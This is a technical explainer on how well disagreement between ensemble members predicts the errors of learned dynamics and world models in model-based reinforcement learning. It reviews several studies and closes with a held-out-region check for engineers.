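Suppose the five ensemble members predict that the robot will move 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 metres, and it moves 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.27. Their average prediction, 1.0, has a squared error of 0.25, and the variance of the predictions is 0.02.

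The members' average squared error is therefore at least as large as their variance. Whatever the robot does, these five predictions will have an average squared error of at least 0.02. But the variance doesn't measure the error that all members share. Only experiments can show whether the variance and the shared error tend to be large at the same inputs.

Experiments that compare disagreement with error need to define error as either the members' average error or the error of their average prediction. Disagreement is part of the members' average error, so comparing the two will automatically show some relation. The error of the average prediction gives a cleaner test. But PETS and MOPO take each simulated next state from a single member, so the members' own errors also matter.

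The two terms on the right aren't equal even in an ideal small ensemble. If the truth behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, and that distribution has variance $v$, then the expected squared error of the average prediction is $v(1+1/M)$ and the expected variance between members is $v(1-1/M)$. With five members, the squared error should therefore average 1.5 times the disagreement.

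### Ranking the errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test on dynamics models in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used D4RL, a benchmark of recordings of simulated robots controlled by policies of different skill. They trained each ensemble on one policy's data and tested it on data from other policies for the same robot. The simulators are deterministic, so the squared error of a predicted next state contains no noise.

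Their second test used states that a policy reaches by exploiting the model. They trained policies inside the model and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then loaded the states and actions from these policies' rollouts in the model into the real simulator and compared its next states with the model's.

Lu and colleagues compared six measures of uncertainty. The first is the largest difference between any two members' mean predictions, which depends on disagreement alone. The second, used by MOPO, is the largest noise estimate of any member. The total standard deviation and total variance combine the members' noise estimates with their disagreement. The last two are the variance of the log-likelihoods that the members assign to a simulated next state and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one member and the rest. In each cell, the first number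 is the rank correlation with the true squared error and the second is the linear correlation.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies | Hopper, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploited states | Hopper, exploited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| Largest noise estimate | 0.78, 0.55 | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.73, 0.48 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.79, 0.55 |
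| Total variance | 0.82, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.77, 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.50, 0.16 |
| Divergence from the rest | 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.08 | −0.02, 0.06 | 0.22, 0.10 |

Disagreement ranks the errors fairly well on data from other policies. The noise estimates do almost as well, although these simulators have no noise. This makes sense because a member's predicted variance also includes its own systematic error. Combining disagreement with the noise estimates gives the best ranking by a small margin.

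The linear correlations are weaker. At 0.55, a straight line that predicts error from disagreement explains only about 30% of the variation in error.

On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation of the largest difference fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when the states came from policies that exploited the model. A warning is most useful to a planner in those states. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that calibration on average does not prove that uncertainty estimates are calibrated for the plans selected for execution. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans of equal value, and its predictions of their value have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. It will overrate the plan with the highest predicted value by about 2.5 on average. An uncertainty estimate of 1 is therefore right across the 100 plans but far too low for the plan that the planner executes.

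Lu and colleagues also found that errors in a simulated rollout tend to come in spikes, from which the rollout can recover, so they tested how well each measure detects these spikes. The largest difference between members detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but it detected the 10% of states and actions furthest from the training data with an AUROC of only 0.77. So disagreement was a better guide to error than to distance from the training data. This is an advantage for a planner, because a model can be right about states it has never seen.

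Even a high AUROC leaves many false alarms when large errors are rare. For the largest 1% of errors, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of 0.26. Average precision is the share of flagged states that have errors this large, averaged over the possible thresholds. Flagging states at random would give about 0.01, so disagreement helps a lot, but on average roughly three out of four alarms are false.

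Newer work examines world models, which usually predict the future in a compressed representation that they learn from images or other observations. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors near the training data of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, but did so less accurately away from it. Adding a score for how well the training data supported each input worsened the ranking on held-out data in both directions of transfer. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that distance from the data is not the same as error.

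### Evidence from climate forecasts

Climate forecasting resembles predicting the next state of an environment, and researchers can use it to test an ensemble under a gradual shift. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to predict the phase of El Niño up to 24 months ahead. They used climate simulations that run from 1850 to 2100. One ensemble trained on the years up to 1949, one on those up to 2024 and one on those up to 2098.

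In the simulations, disagreement and the members' prediction loss both began to rise around 2040. They rose more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' average entropy fell slightly, so a single network would have become more confident as its predictions got worse.

Disagreement also fell with more training data, as epistemic uncertainty should. On test simulations of 1850 to 1949, the ensembles trained on longer periods disagreed less and predicted better.

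But the increase in disagreement was a poor guide to the increase in loss. The relative increase in disagreement was largest for forecasts a few months ahead, while the loss grew more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase, worsened most, although disagreement rose by similar amounts for all phases. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement signals a harmful shift but isn't designed to predict the resulting errors.

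### Setting the scale over long rollouts

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), the best recent test on a robot, found an even larger gap between how well disagreement ranks errors and how well it matches their size. The paper examines RWM-U, which trains a policy for a four-legged robot inside a learned model and subtracts the disagreement between five predictors from the reward. Singh tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of the robot.

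Error and disagreement usually both grow over a rollout, so they could correlate for that reason alone. Singh therefore checked whether disagreement ranks errors better than the step number does. Disagreement did better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps.

The disagreement was far too small relative to the errors. Only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the disagreement, whereas 68% would be if the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the disagreement. Five members give a noisy estimate of the spread, which lowers the expected share, but an ideal Gaussian ensemble of five would still reach 54% if the variance is calculated by dividing by five, or 59% if by four.

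Much of the gap comes from how the released code runs the model. At each step it averages the five predictions and feeds that average back to every predictor, which erases the accumulated differences between them. Suppose the five predictors always predict moves of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 metres per step, and the robot actually moves 1.1. After ten steps, the average prediction is 10 metres and the robot is at 11, but the five predictions still span only 0.4 metres, as they did after the first step.

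| Rollout of ten steps | Error of the average | Standard deviation between members |
|---|---|---|
| All members continue from the average | 1.0 m | 0.14 m |
| Each member continues from its own prediction | 1.0 m | 1.41 m |

When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. This is a large improvement, but 33% is still only about half of what the share should be.

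In every ensemble that Singh measured, the spread understated the error even at one step. This matters because Singh interprets the penalty in MOPO's theory as covering the error of each single step, which a spread could do without accumulating. One likely reason for the understatement is that the five predictors share most of one network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on.

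Rescaling the ensemble's spread helps somewhat. Singh fitted a correction factor for each rollout length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. For the released model, the share of errors within one standard deviation was then about right, but the share within two was not, so the corrected spread was still inaccurate for the largest errors. The evidence was mixed on recordings that a model had not trained on. The study covers only one robot with one gait, and nobody knows whether the released model had trained on the ten test recordings.

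The members' noise estimates can't fill the gap in RWM-U. Its code draws a prediction $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and trains on the squared error of that draw. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=0$. Training therefore drives the noise estimates towards zero however large the errors are. With the Gaussian likelihood that PETS and MOPO use, the estimates would have grown to match the errors.

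*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) reports the opposite problem in one-step predictions on Hopper, where the ensemble's total uncertainty was too high. If each member's noise estimate already covers its whole error, adding the disagreement counts the disagreement twice. In the example at the start, the members would learn an average variance of 0.27, and adding the disagreement would give 0.29, although the ensemble's squared error is only 0.25.

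### Improving a policy

MOPO's theory assumes an estimate $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. With a suitable weight $\lambda$, the return the model predicts under the penalized reward $r-\lambda u$ is then never higher than the policy's true return, so maximizing the predicted return gives a policy that performs at least as well as predicted.

Disagreement can't guarantee this. In the example, the average prediction is off by 0.5 metres, but the member furthest from the average differs from it by only 0.2 metres. Raising $\lambda$ by a factor of 2.5 would make up the difference there, but no value of $\lambda$ helps at a state where all the members make the same wrong prediction.

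Yu and colleagues compared several penalties, including one based on the largest distance of any ensemble member from the average and one based on the model's true error. They used two standard tasks and two that needed new behaviour. The jumping task used data from a robot that had learned to run, and the angle task used data from a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over six seeds.

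| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Both penalties greatly increased returns on the tasks that needed new behaviour, though returns were 11% lower with the disagreement penalty than with the learned-noise penalty. On HalfCheetah, neither clearly improved on using no penalty.

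The jumping task also shows that returns are a poor way to judge the accuracy of an uncertainty estimate. The learned noise gave a higher return than the true error did, although no estimate of the error can be more accurate than the error itself.

A penalty can rank errors well and still not produce a good policy. In tests by Lu and colleagues, total standard deviation and total variance ranked errors about equally well, since the variance is roughly the square of the standard deviation and squaring hardly changes the order of the states. But squaring makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the rest. Policies trained with the variance as the penalty never did well on Hopper, while on HalfCheetah the variance gave significant gains.

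The best weight on the penalty also varied. With the total standard deviation as the penalty on Hopper, the best weight was 4.46 for data from a random policy and 37.28 for data from a partly trained one. Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2 by tuning the measure, its weight, the rollout length and the number of ensemble members for each dataset. Much of what a penalty achieves may therefore depend on tuning, but they changed all four settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

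It may be possible to learn a good policy without using disagreement. Benechehab and colleagues compared ensembles with a single autoregressive model, which predicts the next state one part at a time, basing each part on the earlier ones. They used the single model's own predicted standard deviation as its penalty. For the ensemble, they chose the best of three measures, two of which include disagreement. The scores are for Hopper, averaged over three seeds.

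| Training data | Autoregressive model | Ordinary single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| All data from training that policy | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 64.2 | – | 32.1 |

The autoregressive model also had the best-calibrated one-step predictions, which Benechehab and colleagues believe explains its success. But the ensemble may have had unusually inaccurate members. With data from the partly trained policy, the ensemble left 0.47% of the variance in the next state unexplained, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary single network. Averaging the members' predictions can't raise the squared error above their average, so the members were probably much less accurate than the single network. The comparison shows that one network can be enough on Hopper, but not that disagreement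 was why the ensemble did worse.

It also matters which error the disagreement predicts. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model trained to predict rewards and values, on a running task. Returns fell as the errors in task variables grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicted reward stayed small at every size. The largest model predicted rewards almost as well as any other but had the worst errors in task variables, and its return collapsed. The comparison covers one task and five related models, but it means that an ensemble's reward predictions could agree and be accurate while its predictions of the robot's motion are too poor for planning.

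### A check with held-out regions

An engineer can test disagreement on recorded data before relying on it. The usual random split into training and test transitions is too easy, because nearly every test transition has a close neighbour in the training data. The transfer test by Lu and colleagues is a better model, since it leaves out everything that one policy collected. The same approach works for floors, rooms, loads or ranges of speed:

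1. Remove every recording from one region or policy. Train the ensemble on the rest, with the same network size and training length as in actual use.
2. On the removed recordings, compute the variance between members and the squared error of the average prediction. Do this for single steps and for rollouts as long as the planner's, feeding predictions back in the same way as the planner does.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between disagreement and error, and the ratio of average squared error to average disagreement. Compare the ratio with the one on held-out recordings from familiar regions.
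4. Return some of the removed recordings to the training data, retrain and measure again on those still held out.
5. Repeat the procedure for every region.

The engineer should measure errors in the variables that the task depends on, such as the robot's position. If outcomes are noisy, the engineer also has to estimate the noise variance from repeated trials and subtract it.

The engineer should compare this rank correlation with those for distance from the training data, the number of simulated steps and one network's noise estimate, which all take less computation than an ensemble. For ranking, an ensemble is worth the extra computation only if disagreement does better than these. The engineer should also calculate the correlation within each region. If every tile state has more disagreement and more error than every carpet state, the correlation over both floors will be high even if disagreement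 doesn't predict which tile states have more error. The engineer could then use disagreement to keep the robot off tile, but not to choose a path across it.

Suppose the check for tile gives these hypothetical results:

| Tile recordings in the training data | Disagreement on tile | Squared error on tile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.200 | 10 |
| 5 drives | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 50 drives | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.5 |

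Disagreement falls as the error falls, so it would help to decide when the robot has seen enough tile. But the ratio of error to disagreement also falls, from 10 to the ideal value of 1.5, so no single correction factor can convert disagreement into error. A factor chosen on familiar floors would make the estimated error on an unfamiliar floor almost seven times too small.

If disagreement in the top row were no higher than on carpet, the ensemble would have failed to detect that tile was new. If disagreement stayed high after 50 drives while the error fell, the remaining spread would probably come from the training procedure, and a planner would avoid tile unnecessarily.

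The number of regions limits what the check can show, however many transitions each contains. Singh makes the same point about trajectories. With four independent trajectories, even a unanimous result has a p-value of 1/8 in an exact two-sided test, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six. An engineer with recordings from three floors can find out that disagreement fails to predict error, but success on all three is only weak evidence that it will predict error on a fourth.

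Holding out regions also doesn't reproduce a planner's tendency to exploit the model's errors. To test for this, the engineer can train a policy in the model, run it briefly on the robot where that is safe, and compare disagreement with error along its path. The policy favors states that look good under the model, so its path is likely to include errors that none of the earlier recordings reveal.
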